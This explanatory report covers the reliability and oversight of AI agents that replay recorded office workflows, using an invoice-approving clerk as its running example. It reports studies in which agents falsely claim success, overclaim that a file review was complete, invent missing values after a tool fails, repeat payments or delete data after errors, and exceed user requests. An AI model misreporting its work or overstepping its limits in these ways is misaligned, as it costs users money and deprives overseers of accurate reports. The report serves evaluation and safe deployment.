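The T²ε result is a worst case for a system that learned its actions from the demonstrations alone. An agent that reads a skill also has general knowledge from its training and can plan a way back to the invoice list from an unfamiliar screen, so the formula doesn't predict its failure rate. But the agent still lacks the clerk's local rules. If it finds an invoice approved but missing from the spreadsheet, it can't tell from the skill whether to add the line or leave the invoice alone.

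Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, tested recovery by causing mistakes on purpose. Their benchmark, AnTrap, has 236 phone tasks. During a run, the software might move the agent's click off its target, freeze the screen or force the agent into a loop. Each of 16 models had three attempts at a task and passed if it succeeded once.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of the models on the undisturbed tasks, at 74.2%. Its rate fell to 69.9% with misplaced clicks and 61.9% with loops. People scored 94.1% without disturbances and averaged 93.4% with those that could be applied to them. The agent evidently recovers from many single slips, so the theory's worst case is too pessimistic for it, but it has more trouble when a problem lasts for several steps.

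Gan and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GUI-Owl-7B, by rewarding it for completed tasks. Practice on undisturbed tasks raised its success with unexpected windows only from 43.2% to 45.3%, while practice with such windows raised it to 54.2%. This fits the reasoning behind DAgger, although the model learned from rewards rather than an expert's corrections. Practice with loops raised success only from 35.6% to 36.4%. The researchers think that the agents rely too much on the current screen and too little on what has happened before, whereas GPT-4o's search failed because it relied too much on its history. An agent has to use its history to notice that it is repeating itself, but discard the parts that are no longer true.

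The clerk can apply the idea behind DAgger without training anything. She can watch the agent's first few runs and, when it reaches a state she never demonstrated, add what she would do there to the skill. A second perfect demonstration wouldn't cover that state, because it would follow the same path as the first.

### Does a skill survive because it contains no coordinates?

Supporters of written skills argue that these skills should survive an interface redesign because they describe what the user wants. The instruction "If the amounts match, approve the invoice" applies wherever the button is.

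In 2016, Barman, Chasins, Bodik and Gulwani presented Ringer, which turned a person's demonstration on a website into a reusable script. Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026), in *EchoPath*, attribute Ringer's robustness to its reliance on the parts of a page that users see, which are relatively stable. A shop may rewrite the code behind its checkout while the button is still labelled "Buy". But visible wording also changes, and for the clerk, a button's change from "Approve" to "Release for payment" matters more than a change in its position.

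A test of AppAgent-Claw, the replay tool that stores a small image of each control, complicates the argument. The tool looks for a control in three stages:

1. It searches for the small image near the recorded position.
2. If that fails, it searches the whole monitor for a larger image that includes the control's surroundings.
3. If that also fails, it clicks at the recorded position, adjusted for the size of the monitor.

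Song and colleagues recorded five short workflows on a Mac, such as creating a note and sending a chat message, and replayed each ten times on the same machine. All 50 runs succeeded. The small image was enough for 85.2% of the clicks. They then ran three of the workflows three times under each of three changes (dark mode, a zoomed app, and a different starting state), and all 27 runs succeeded.

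In dark mode, the small image never matched, and the tool used the stored relative position for 94.9% of the clicks. The stored positions still worked because dark mode changes the colours of the controls but not their locations. If a button moves, its image may still match, but its stored position is wrong. Whether images or coordinates are more fragile therefore depends on what has changed. A written skill depends less on both, but it relies on the executor to find the right control.

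The 27 successes are also limited evidence because they come from three workflows on one computer, and the tool repeated almost the same actions each time. No button moved to another menu and no form gained a field. Song and colleagues say their results don't establish that the tool works reliably after arbitrary redesigns or on other devices.

Even without a redesign, the three stages wouldn't stop the tool from approving Cato's invoice by mistake in December. The Approve button in the third row looks the same as it did in November, so the small image matches immediately. After each click, the tool checks the result, often by waiting up to two seconds for the next step's control to appear. This check would also pass, because Cato's invoice would open the same confirmation as Acme's. The tool can save its search images for diagnosis when it can't find a control or a check fails, but here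 it would detect no failure.

EchoPath handles identical buttons more cautiously. It compares a stored image of the control, scaled to different sizes, with the current screen, and clicks only if the best match is good enough and clearly better than the next best. Four identical Approve buttons would score almost the same, so EchoPath should not click any of them. It can then use a model to find the control, or return the task to an agent to make a new plan.

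EchoPath builds workflows from an agent's own successful runs rather than from human demonstrations. In the main test, agents first completed 159 OSWorld tasks on a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel screen, then repeated them at 1,600 × 900 using the stored actions. With OpenAI's Codex, the repeat succeeded on 145 tasks (91.2%). The success rates were 92.8% with Claude Code and 87.3% with Kimi Code.

With Codex, EchoPath's median repeat took 20,370 tokens and about two minutes. When the researchers instead gave the model the earlier run as text and let it plan the task again, its success rate was about the same (91.8%), but it used 586,386 tokens and took more than five minutes.

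Codex failed on 14 of the 159 tasks, all of which an agent had already completed once. A change of resolution is also a mild form of interface drift. Zhao and colleagues say their tests don't establish robustness to broad interface drift, and they list rearranged toolbars and translated menus among the remaining weaknesses.

Finding the control may be the weak point for a written skill too. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 80.3% of tasks when the software gave it the positions of the controls, but only 45.3% when it had to find them in the screenshot. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap, and using the accessibility tree avoids part of the problem.

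The argument for written skills is strong when a control has only moved or changed colour. It is weaker when the program's steps or the meaning of its buttons have changed, because the skill then describes a procedure that no longer exists. Written skills offer no protection against a filter left on from earlier use, since neither the interface nor the instructions have changed.

### Tests with interruptions and altered starting points

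Several benchmarks disturb agents on purpose, although most don't use recorded workflows. Besides D-GARA and AnTrap, they include *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a desktop benchmark, and *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a set of recorded screenshots. For each benchmark, the table shows the agent that did best on the undisturbed tasks.

| Benchmark | Disturbance | Agent | Success without it | Success with it |
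|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGUI | Altered starting states in desktop and web programs | The researchers' agent with GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 41.0% |
| D-GARA | Pop-ups, crashes and permission requests on Android | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| AnTrap | Unexpected windows on Android | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| GUI-Robust | Login pages, advertisements, loading delays and similar problems in screenshots | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 21.6% | 4.7% |

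The rows aren't comparable because the tasks, models and scoring differ. GUI-Robust is especially strict. It counts a task as complete only if every action and click position matches the recorded solution, so an agent that finds another valid route fails. AnTrap is more lenient because it allows three attempts, but the clerk can't make three attempts at a payment.

WorldGUI comes closest to the problem of a half-finished run. The researchers took 111 tasks in ten common programs, such as Excel and PowerPoint, and created 500 variants by performing some actions before the agent started. In some variants, a menu the agent needs is already open. An agent that follows its plan without checking the screen clicks the menu again, which closes it.

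The GPT-5.1 agent completed 52.1% of the variants in which part of the task was already done, 43.1% of those with a small change (such as a different tab), and 34.1% of those that required extra steps to get back to the task. Even when part of the task was already done, the agent succeeded less often than from the normal starting point. The mix of tasks differs between these groups, which may explain part of the gap. People who had watched a tutorial once also did worse on the variants, by 4 to 14 percentage points depending on the type of program, while the agent did worse by 17 to 34 points.

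Checks during the run helped the researchers' agent, which decides before each step whether to carry it out, skip it or rewrite it. With GPT-4o as its model, removing this check lowered overall success from 26.0% to 19.8%. Removing the check on individual actions lowered it to 9.7%. A clerk's skill could include a simple version of the step check, such as "if the invoice is already approved, don't open it again, but make sure it has a line in the spreadsheet".

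D-GARA shows how much the type of interruption matters. Its 152 tasks use popular shopping, travel and social media apps, and the interruptions appear while the agent is working. When an update notice offered both "Install Now" and "Close", agents typically chose "Close" and continued. The researchers then removed the easy option, so the agent had to go through the interruption and find its way back. Of the tasks it could normally do, one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, completed 96.2% with the easy option and 41.3% without it. An expired login is more like the harder version, because the clerk can't close the login page and carry on approving invoices.

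Some of the measured losses may be due to chance. Gemini completed 122 of the D-GARA tasks without interruptions and 104 with them, but only 90 in both conditions. It therefore completed 14 tasks with interruptions that it failed without them. A pop-up is unlikely to have made those tasks easier, so the agent's results probably vary a good deal from run to run even without interruptions.

None of the four benchmarks tests a skill made from a user's recording, and none moves or renames the program's own buttons. WorldGUI comes closest to testing such a skill, because its agents received the subtitles of a tutorial video for the task. The subtitles helped, since removing them lowered success from 42.9% to 28.6% in a smaller comparison across five programs, but altered starting states still caused many failures.

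AppAgent-Claw's test uses a person's recordings, but no model interprets them when the workflow runs. None of these studies makes a skill from a recording in one version of a program and then runs it in the next, which the clerk's assistant will have to do after the first major update. The claim that skills survive redesigns therefore still rests mostly on reasoning.

### When the agent should have stopped

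An agent that can get past unexpected pop-ups may also dismiss a warning that matters. For example, an accounting program might display the message "This invoice may be a duplicate. Continue?" An agent trying to reach the Approve button may treat this like any other pop-up and press Continue, which could pay the supplier twice. A script that stopped because it couldn't find the button would have avoided the duplicate payment.

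Most robustness tests can't detect an agent that carries on when it should stop. Every task in AnTrap can be completed, so carrying on is always the right choice. D-GARA scores a run by whether the app reaches the desired final screen. An agent trained to do well on such tests learns to push past obstacles, but in a payment system it should sometimes stop.

GUI-Robust is more useful here because the agent can choose to call a person. Its 200 abnormal tasks include login pages and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. When a login page appeared unexpectedly on one website, UI-TARS should have reported it but tried to click the site's name again. On a live site, this would have returned it to the login page indefinitely. Yang and colleagues warn that similar behaviour could lead an agent to delete something by accident or enter a password repeatedly.

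More general models seemed better at recognising the problem. GPT-4o chose the correct type of action in 55.1% of steps on the abnormal tasks, almost the same as the 56.3% on normal ones. It completed none of the abnormal tasks, but it completed almost none of the normal ones either, because it could rarely identify where to click. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests used fixed screenshots, so we can't infer from the results how often a current agent would stop when it should.

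EchoPath's design shows how hard it is to separate interruptions the model can clear from decisions a person should make. When a dialogue covers the control the model needs, EchoPath's instructions let the model press one "safe" button to dismiss, continue, cancel or close the dialogue, but forbid it to move on with the rest of the task. That is sensible for a notice about a new feature, but for the duplicate-invoice warning, pressing "continue" could be the decision that the clerk should make.

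The check before a replay has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues tested EchoPath's check on 50 starting screens that didn't fit the stored workflow, most of them from a different application. It wrongly accepted 11 of these, and wrongly rejected only one of 50 suitable screens. But a leftover filter is much harder to notice than the wrong application, and a check that looks for one familiar button would probably still find that button with the filter on.

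Stopping for every cookie notice or low-battery warning isn't practical either. As with questions about the recording, the decision to stop should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. The agent can close an advertisement or postpone a software update by itself, but it should stop if the program asks for a password, a value that the skill doesn't supply, or confirmation of something that affects a payment.

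This rule also covers the new tax code. A capable model could probably guess a code that the program accepts and get the invoice approved. If the guess was wrong, the clerk might not find out until the company files its tax return. If the agent stopped to ask her instead, it would delay one invoice, and her answer could be added to the skill.

The clerk can say such rules aloud while she records, even if none of these screens appears. For example, she might say, "If it ever warns you about a duplicate, leave the invoice and tell me." She can also write the rules into the skill afterwards.

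## Reliability over repeated runs and the state a failed run leaves

The clerk's assistant may process March's invoices correctly and get April's wrong, even if the accounting program hasn't changed. To decide how far to rely on it, she needs to know how often one run succeeds, how often a whole series of runs succeeds, and how much harm the failed runs do. Most benchmarks report only the first of these.

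Suppose one assistant stops and asks for help with 10% of invoices, while another never stops but approves 1% of them wrongly. At forty invoices a month, the first interrupts the clerk about 48 times a year, and the second makes about five wrong payments. Their success rates, 90% and 99%, don't show this difference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports harm separately from its overall reliability score, as the chance that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by how serious the breach is. In the paper's customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach for every model.

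### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

AnTrap, the phone benchmark that gave agents three attempts at each task, counted a task as passed if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works, but not work such as payments, where every attempt must succeed. For such work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed *pass^k* ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. In τ-bench, an agent changes orders or flight bookings for a simulated customer, and software compares the final database with the correct one.

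If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. For example, suppose the agent processes the same test invoice five times and gets it right four times. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Any three runs include at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%.

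In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Newer agents are more capable but still inconsistent across runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2% of single runs, and its pass^3 was 61.2%.

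The most capable agent isn't always the most consistent. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra got full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. A programmer who can test several attempts might prefer Opus, while the clerk would want Astra's consistency, if it carries over to office work.

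A stable average can also hide changes in individual task results. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two identical rounds, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time.

*SKILL.nb* (2026) is closer to the clerk's situation because it tests saved workflows. Its system stores web tasks as notebooks that combine instructions, code and checks. When the researchers ran the workflows three more times under controlled conditions, the system kept 91.7% of the tasks it had solved initially, losing about one in twelve. The next best method was 15.5 percentage points lower.

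### What the percentages add up to

If steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that a whole run succeeds is the product of the steps' success rates. At 99% per step, a 34-step run succeeds 71% of the time (0.99³⁴). For the run to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.85% of the time, or fail roughly once in 660 steps.

The same calculation applies to whole runs. If each run succeeds 99% of the time, 30 daily runs all succeed 74% of the time, so about one month in four includes a failure. If each invoice has a 99% chance of being right, a batch of forty is completely right 67% of the time.

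It also takes many tests to show that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table gives the exact values.

| Clean test runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
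|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The clerk therefore needs about 300 runs in a row without a failure to show that her workflow fails less than 1% of the time, which would take 25 years at one run a month. If one of the runs fails, she needs about 470 in total. She could count invoices instead and reach 300 in about eight months, but the forty invoices in a batch share the same login, list and filter, so one bad starting state could spoil them all. Forty invoices in one run are therefore weaker evidence than forty separate runs.

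### When failures are not independent

These calculations assume that the outcome of one step or run doesn't affect the next. Within a run, this is usually too pessimistic, because agents recover from many mistakes, as they did in AnTrap. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) cites results from OSWorld 2.0, a set of long professional tasks that each take an agent about 318 tool calls. The best agent fully completed 20.6% of them. If every wrong call had ruined the task, the agent would have needed to get about 99.5% of its calls right. Its real error rate is probably higher than the 0.5% this implies.

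Across runs, failures tend to cluster on the same tasks. If Sonnet 4.6's results had been independent from run to run, its pass^3 would have been 0.702³, or about 35%, instead of 61.2%. Evidently, it nearly always passed or nearly always failed most tasks.

A company might run 100 workflows every night with an average success rate of 99%. If the failures are random, about 74 of the workflows will get through 30 nights without one. But the same average could come from a single workflow that gets stuck on a broken screen every night while the other 99 always succeed. A few test runs would expose the broken workflow, while a random failure on one night in a hundred could easily go unnoticed in 30 tests.

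Some variation arises because language models choose their words partly at random. Developers can reduce this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, although differences in rounding and server load can still change the output. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero and removed some other sources of randomness, two small models became more consistent and a third became less so. Giving the agents a fixed plan to reuse brought little further improvement. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. They used a temperature of zero wherever the model allowed it and still found only modest consistency.

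Clearer instructions helped more. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the task instructions to state what counted as success, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Sonnet 4.6. They took the details from the software that graded the tasks, so an ordinary user might gain less. Clearer instructions for the clerk's task would say that an invoice is finished when its status is "approved" and the spreadsheet has exactly one line for it.

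Better models may not solve the problem by themselves. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy improved greatly over two years of model releases, but their overall reliability score improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can do the same task in more ways. The score depends on how the researchers chose and weighted its parts, and they tested models on only two benchmarks.

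### What failed runs left behind in 28 workflows

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, August 2026) measured both success and damage on 28 workflows in Windows programs, and compared instructions from experts with instructions generated from a recording. In 17 of the workflows the agent has to change something, for example by adding a patient in DSWin, a program for dental practices, or setting up a payroll in the business software Adempiere. The other 11 involve opening a program, looking something up or adding two numbers. Experts or working staff confirmed that 18 of the 28 workflows were realistic.

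Each run began on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers could reset, and the agent had 15 minutes. Software recorded the relevant files and records before and after the run. A *validator* checked the result without relying on the agent's report. For example, if the task was to change a patient's phone number, it compared the two copies of the database and accepted the run only if the intended change was the only difference. Combining the agent's report with the validator's result gives four outcomes.

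| | Acceptable final state | Wrong final state |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | Valid success | Invalid success |
| Agent stops, fails or runs out of time | Valid failure | Invalid failure |

An invalid success is a *silent failure*, because the agent reports that everything went well. *Atomicity* is the share of runs that end in a valid success or a valid failure. The term comes from databases, where an atomic transaction either happens completely or has no effect. Reintjes and colleagues use it slightly more broadly, since a run that looks up a patient and returns the wrong number also counts as an invalid success, even though it changes nothing.

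Experts wrote one set of step-by-step instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the other set, using a single screen recording of an expert for each workflow, and nobody edited it. In the results table, "unsafe" combines invalid successes and invalid failures.

| Agent | Valid success, expert instructions | Valid success, from recording | Unsafe, expert instructions | Unsafe, from recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
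| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 50.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 46.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Opus 4.6 completed 22 workflows with the expert instructions and 14 with the recording's, and had three unsafe outcomes in each case. The extra failures left the programs as they should be, but the rate of unsafe outcomes rose from about one for every seven completed workflows to about one for every five. Sonnet, Haiku and Kimi also completed between five and seven fewer workflows with the recording's instructions, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

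GPT-5.4 had perfect atomicity but completed only one of the 28 workflows under either set of instructions. An agent that did nothing would also leave the records intact. Reintjes and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's behaviour as conservative, but the workflows include tasks as simple as saving a file in Notepad, so the model may have worked badly with the test software.

In practice, the clerk would see only the agent's reports. With instructions from the recording, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 each reported 16 successes, of which two of Opus's and nine of Kimi's were false. With the expert instructions, three of Opus's 25 reported successes were false, as were eight of Kimi's 20.

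In one silent failure, an agent adding a new patient in DSWin reported success and returned plausible personal and insurance details, but one insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A receptionist reading the report would have had no reason to doubt it, and the practice might not have noticed the error until an insurer rejected a bill. If the agent had stopped before saving, somebody would only have had to enter the patient again.

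Each agent attempted each workflow only once per set of instructions, so the study can't measure pass^k. Two false reports out of 16 are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 38%, and GPT-5.4's 56 runs without an unsafe outcome are consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%.

The models are also no longer the newest. By July 2026, leading agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench*. They would probably complete more of the 28 workflows, but nobody has measured whether they would also make fewer false reports.

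The recording in the comparison also had to supply less information than the clerk's does. The researchers provided a *task contract* with the starting state, the goal, the values that vary and the form of the answer, so only the steps had to come from the recording. The clerk's assistant also has to infer most of the contract. On the other hand, Gemini had only the video with the mouse clicks highlighted, and a recorder that also logs keystrokes would give the model more information.

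### False reports of success

The silent failure rate depends on the denominator. With the recording's instructions, Opus 4.6 failed silently twice, which is 7% of its 28 runs, 12.5% of its 16 reported successes, and 14% of the 14 workflows it didn't complete correctly. The clerk needs the share of reported successes, because those are the runs she is tempted not to check.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines failures in 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45–48% of its failures, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database showed no refund. Such false claims appeared in about 6% of all conversations. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of failures included a false claim.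 This suggests that an independent check helps, although the telecom tasks also differ in other ways.

Asking another model to read the transcript is a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani gave five models pairs of prompts and transcripts in several forms and measured how well they could separate false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The models tended to accept a run as successful when the agent sounded confident at the end.

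It helps more if the agent has to look at the result before it reports. In *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), four models designed mechanical parts by writing code, and software measured every part. When the models had one attempt and saw no measurements, 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) were silent failures. When they had to see the final part's measurements before reporting it done, the number fell to five (3.2%).

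In a further test, the models received the same measurements but could report success without waiting for those of the final part. They produced 14 silent failures, compared with five when they had to wait, which suggests that having the information available isn't enough. That difference is borderline statistically (p = 0.056), but the difference in accuracy is much clearer, with reports of success correct 96.0% of the time with the requirement and 67.6% without it. Even then, one model noticed that a hole was only half the required length and still reported the part as done.

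An agent working through the screen could do something similar by reopening each invoice and reading its saved status. But *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that screen-based agents often rely on what is visible and stop without checking that their changes were saved.

Newer models also misreport how much work they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent read a single line unique to it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Opus 5 left files unread in 61 of its 100 runs. It admitted this in 25 of them and falsely claimed a full review in the other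 36.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. These false claims aren't always silent failures, because an agent can sometimes do a good review without reading everything. Checking the invoice count, which is used to guard against a leftover filter, would also reveal a false claim to have processed the whole folder.

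Agents may also make up a missing value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This happened mostly when the tool's reply didn't indicate the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a way to report a failure cut the rate roughly tenfold. In the clerk's case, an agent without that sentence in its prompt could respond to an empty reply from the order search by inventing an order amount that happens to match the invoice.

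### When half the work has already happened

Suppose the agent approves an invoice and then can't add it to the spreadsheet because a colleague has the file open. The approval has already taken effect, so if the agent starts again from the beginning, it may approve a second payment.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied what agents do after a program fails partway through. They used AppWorld, a test environment with simulated shopping, mail and payment apps, where agents act by writing short programs. A program that stops with an error may already have changed some data. The researchers replayed 200 such errors and compared the databases before the error, just after it and at the end of the run. In 143 cases, they could confirm a half-finished change and judge the outcome. The agent went on to do something harmful in 30 of these, a rate of 24.6% after adjusting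 for the sampling method (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

Twenty of the 30 agents repeated something they had already done. Four deleted something unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a shopping cart the user had filled earlier. The other six made a new mistake, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. In all 30 cases, the damage remained at the end of the run.

Blocking repeated commands can prevent some duplicates, but it misses harmful actions that happen only once. A simple rule that looked for repeats found 75% of the duplicates in the sample but only 41% of all the harm. Blocking every command with the same content as an earlier one would also stop legitimate work. For example, if the clerk's assistant refused to pay the same supplier the same amount twice, it would block next month's rent.

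Ordinary software often prevents duplicate operations by giving each operation an identifier and ignoring any later request with the same identifier. Trofimov and Novikov tried this in a small pilot with the model gpt-oss-20b, but the model gave the repeated operation a new identifier. The software running the agent would have to assign the identifiers instead, for example from the invoice number.

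Most of the agents in this study used older models, and nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app. Some of the new mistakes may also have been ordinary planning errors unrelated to the interruption. The 24.6% is therefore a poor estimate for the clerk's assistant, but any agent that resumes without checking what it has already done may repeat a completed step.

Few systems can undo such damage. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, only 27 of the 435 works covered offer any way to roll back changes.

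### How far to trust a validator

All these measurements depend on the validator, which can also be wrong. Rodrigues and colleagues made their checks stricter and regraded 519 attempts. Eighteen results changed from pass to fail, and none changed the other way. The original checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set. One missed failure was a plate whose holes didn't go all the way through. Excluding one ambiguous task, a human engineer accepted three of 18 results that the software had counted as silent failures.

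Trofimov and Novikov's own software initially had a different fault. It skipped large database tables, so the shopping carts seemed unchanged whatever the agent did. They found the fault by testing the software on cases where they knew something had changed. The clerk could likewise enter a deliberate mistake in a test copy and see whether her check finds it.

An agent can also reach the correct result after skipping a step. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can issue a return without the customer's confirmation and still leave the right records in the database. Advani cites research in which 27–78% of apparently successful runs on the same benchmark broke some part of the required procedure.

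A recording of matching invoices doesn't show that the clerk compares the amounts, and a validator can miss whether an agent does so for the same reason. If the validator checks only the final records, it would pass an agent that approves invoices without comparing the amounts, however many times the clerk repeated the test, unless she included an invoice that doesn't match.

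## The oversight a workflow needs before it runs unattended

So far the clerk has been at her desk whenever the agent processed invoices. The next step is to let it start by itself on the first working day of each month, while she does something else or is on holiday.

In an *attended run*, a person starts the workflow and watches it, ready to take over. In a *supervised run*, the agent works by itself, but a person is available to answer its questions and approves certain steps before they take effect. An *unattended run* starts on a schedule or from a trigger, such as an incoming email, and nobody is watching or ready to step in.

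Companies that use robotic process automation have made a similar distinction for years. An attended robot works on an employee's own computer, usually when she asks it to. An unattended robot works on a separate machine under its own account, while a central program schedules it, keeps its logs and raises an alert when it stops. Making an attended robot unattended therefore changes its account, machine and monitoring, whereas a clerk who schedules her own skill may change only the start time.

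Having nobody watching also matters more with an agent than with a software robot. A robot that can't find the Approve button usually stops, and somebody looks into it the next morning, but an agent may find another way to get the invoice approved.

Unattended agents are already on sale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 deployed agents, lists six business products whose agents can start from an event such as a new email and finish the task without human involvement. Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit are among them. Most of the 30 agents let users stop them, but some lack fine-grained controls for doing so.

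### The argument for letting it run alone

After three good months, the clerk might reason like this:

1. It worked while I watched.
2. Later months will be similar.
3. I would notice a failure.
4. I could undo a mistake.

She concludes that the invoice workflow can run alone, but all four of her premises are weaker than they look, and with invoices, money leaves the company. She would probably be right about a workflow that saves a weekly sales report in a folder, because the report looks the same every week, a missing file is easy to spot, and she can delete a wrong one.

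### "It worked while I watched"

When the clerk watches a run, she may help it succeed. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, users interrupted Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, in 3.5–5.2% of turns and corrected it after about 46% of their prompts. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Programming is more open-ended than invoice work, so the clerk probably steps in less often. But if she closed a pop-up or reminded the agent about freight, that run doesn't show what the agent would have done alone. She should count only the runs she didn't touch, and add to the skill anything she had to tell the agent.

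She should also read the whole skill before she relies on it, looking for values from the recording that should have been parameters and for places where the agent has no instruction to stop. The table gives four examples.

| Line in the draft | Problem | Better line |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the folder Invoices/November." | The month is a constant | "Open the folder for the month named in the request. If it doesn't exist, stop." |
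| "Enter cost centre 4100." | This was Acme's cost centre | "Use the supplier's cost centre from the list. If the supplier isn't on it, hold the invoice." |
| "If the order number isn't found, use the closest match." | The agent may compare the invoice with somebody else's order | "If the order number isn't found, hold the invoice." |
| "Continue until every invoice is approved." | The agent can't finish while any invoice is on hold | "Continue until every invoice is either approved or on the list of held invoices." |

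The last line is the easiest to overlook because it sounds natural, but it gives the agent a reason to approve an invoice that doesn't match its order.

Explicit limits seem to make agents less likely to exceed their instructions. Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, describes a study of about 7,500 runs by coding agents. When the researchers removed one sentence about obtaining the user's consent, the share of Claude Code runs that went beyond the request rose from 0% to 17.1%. In a second study, agents received 2,208 vague requests to manage computer systems, and 55.8–67.8% of the runs broke at least one limit. Warnings about possible consequences did little to restrain the agents when it was unclear what they should act on. For the clerk, "if two suppliers have the same name, approve neither invoice" would probably help more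 than "be careful with payments".

After correcting the skill, she needs to test it on invoices that weren't in the recording, some ordinary and some deliberately awkward.

| Test invoice | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The amount matches the order | Approved, with one line in the spreadsheet |
| Freight appears on a separate line | Approved, with the freight in its own cost centre |
| The amount is €40 above the order | Held, with a message for the colleague who placed the order |
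| The company has already paid this invoice | Held |
| A known supplier gives a new bank account | Held, with the supplier's record unchanged |
| The scan is unreadable | Held |
| The document is a credit note | Held |

She needs to test the agent on both ordinary and awkward invoices, because it could pass a test of only ordinary ones by approving everything, or a test of only awkward ones by holding everything.

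Anthropic advises users to check Claude's displayed thinking to confirm that it has loaded the skill. A schedule sends the same request every time, so the clerk should test that exact wording. If the agent doesn't load the skill, it may approve invoices by its own rules.

### "Later months will be similar"

By next summer, the accounting program will probably have been updated, the company may have new cost centres, and the assistant's maker may have replaced the model.

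The maker can also change how much the agent does without asking. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in *auto mode*, in which an automated check, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A clerk who tested her workflow in September, when the app asked before each step, might find in November that it no longer asks. Her company should set the mode itself instead of relying on the default.

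Skills need upkeep for the same reason. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends giving them owners, version control and regular reviews, because a change in the workflow, the policy or the system can make a skill wrong. The clerk is the natural owner of the invoice skill. She would receive its alerts, decide when to retest it and be able to switch off its schedule. A colleague would need the same powers while she is away. Each version of the skill should have a number, and the log of each run should record that number, the model and the version of the accounting program. If June's run goes wrong, she can then see what has changed since May.

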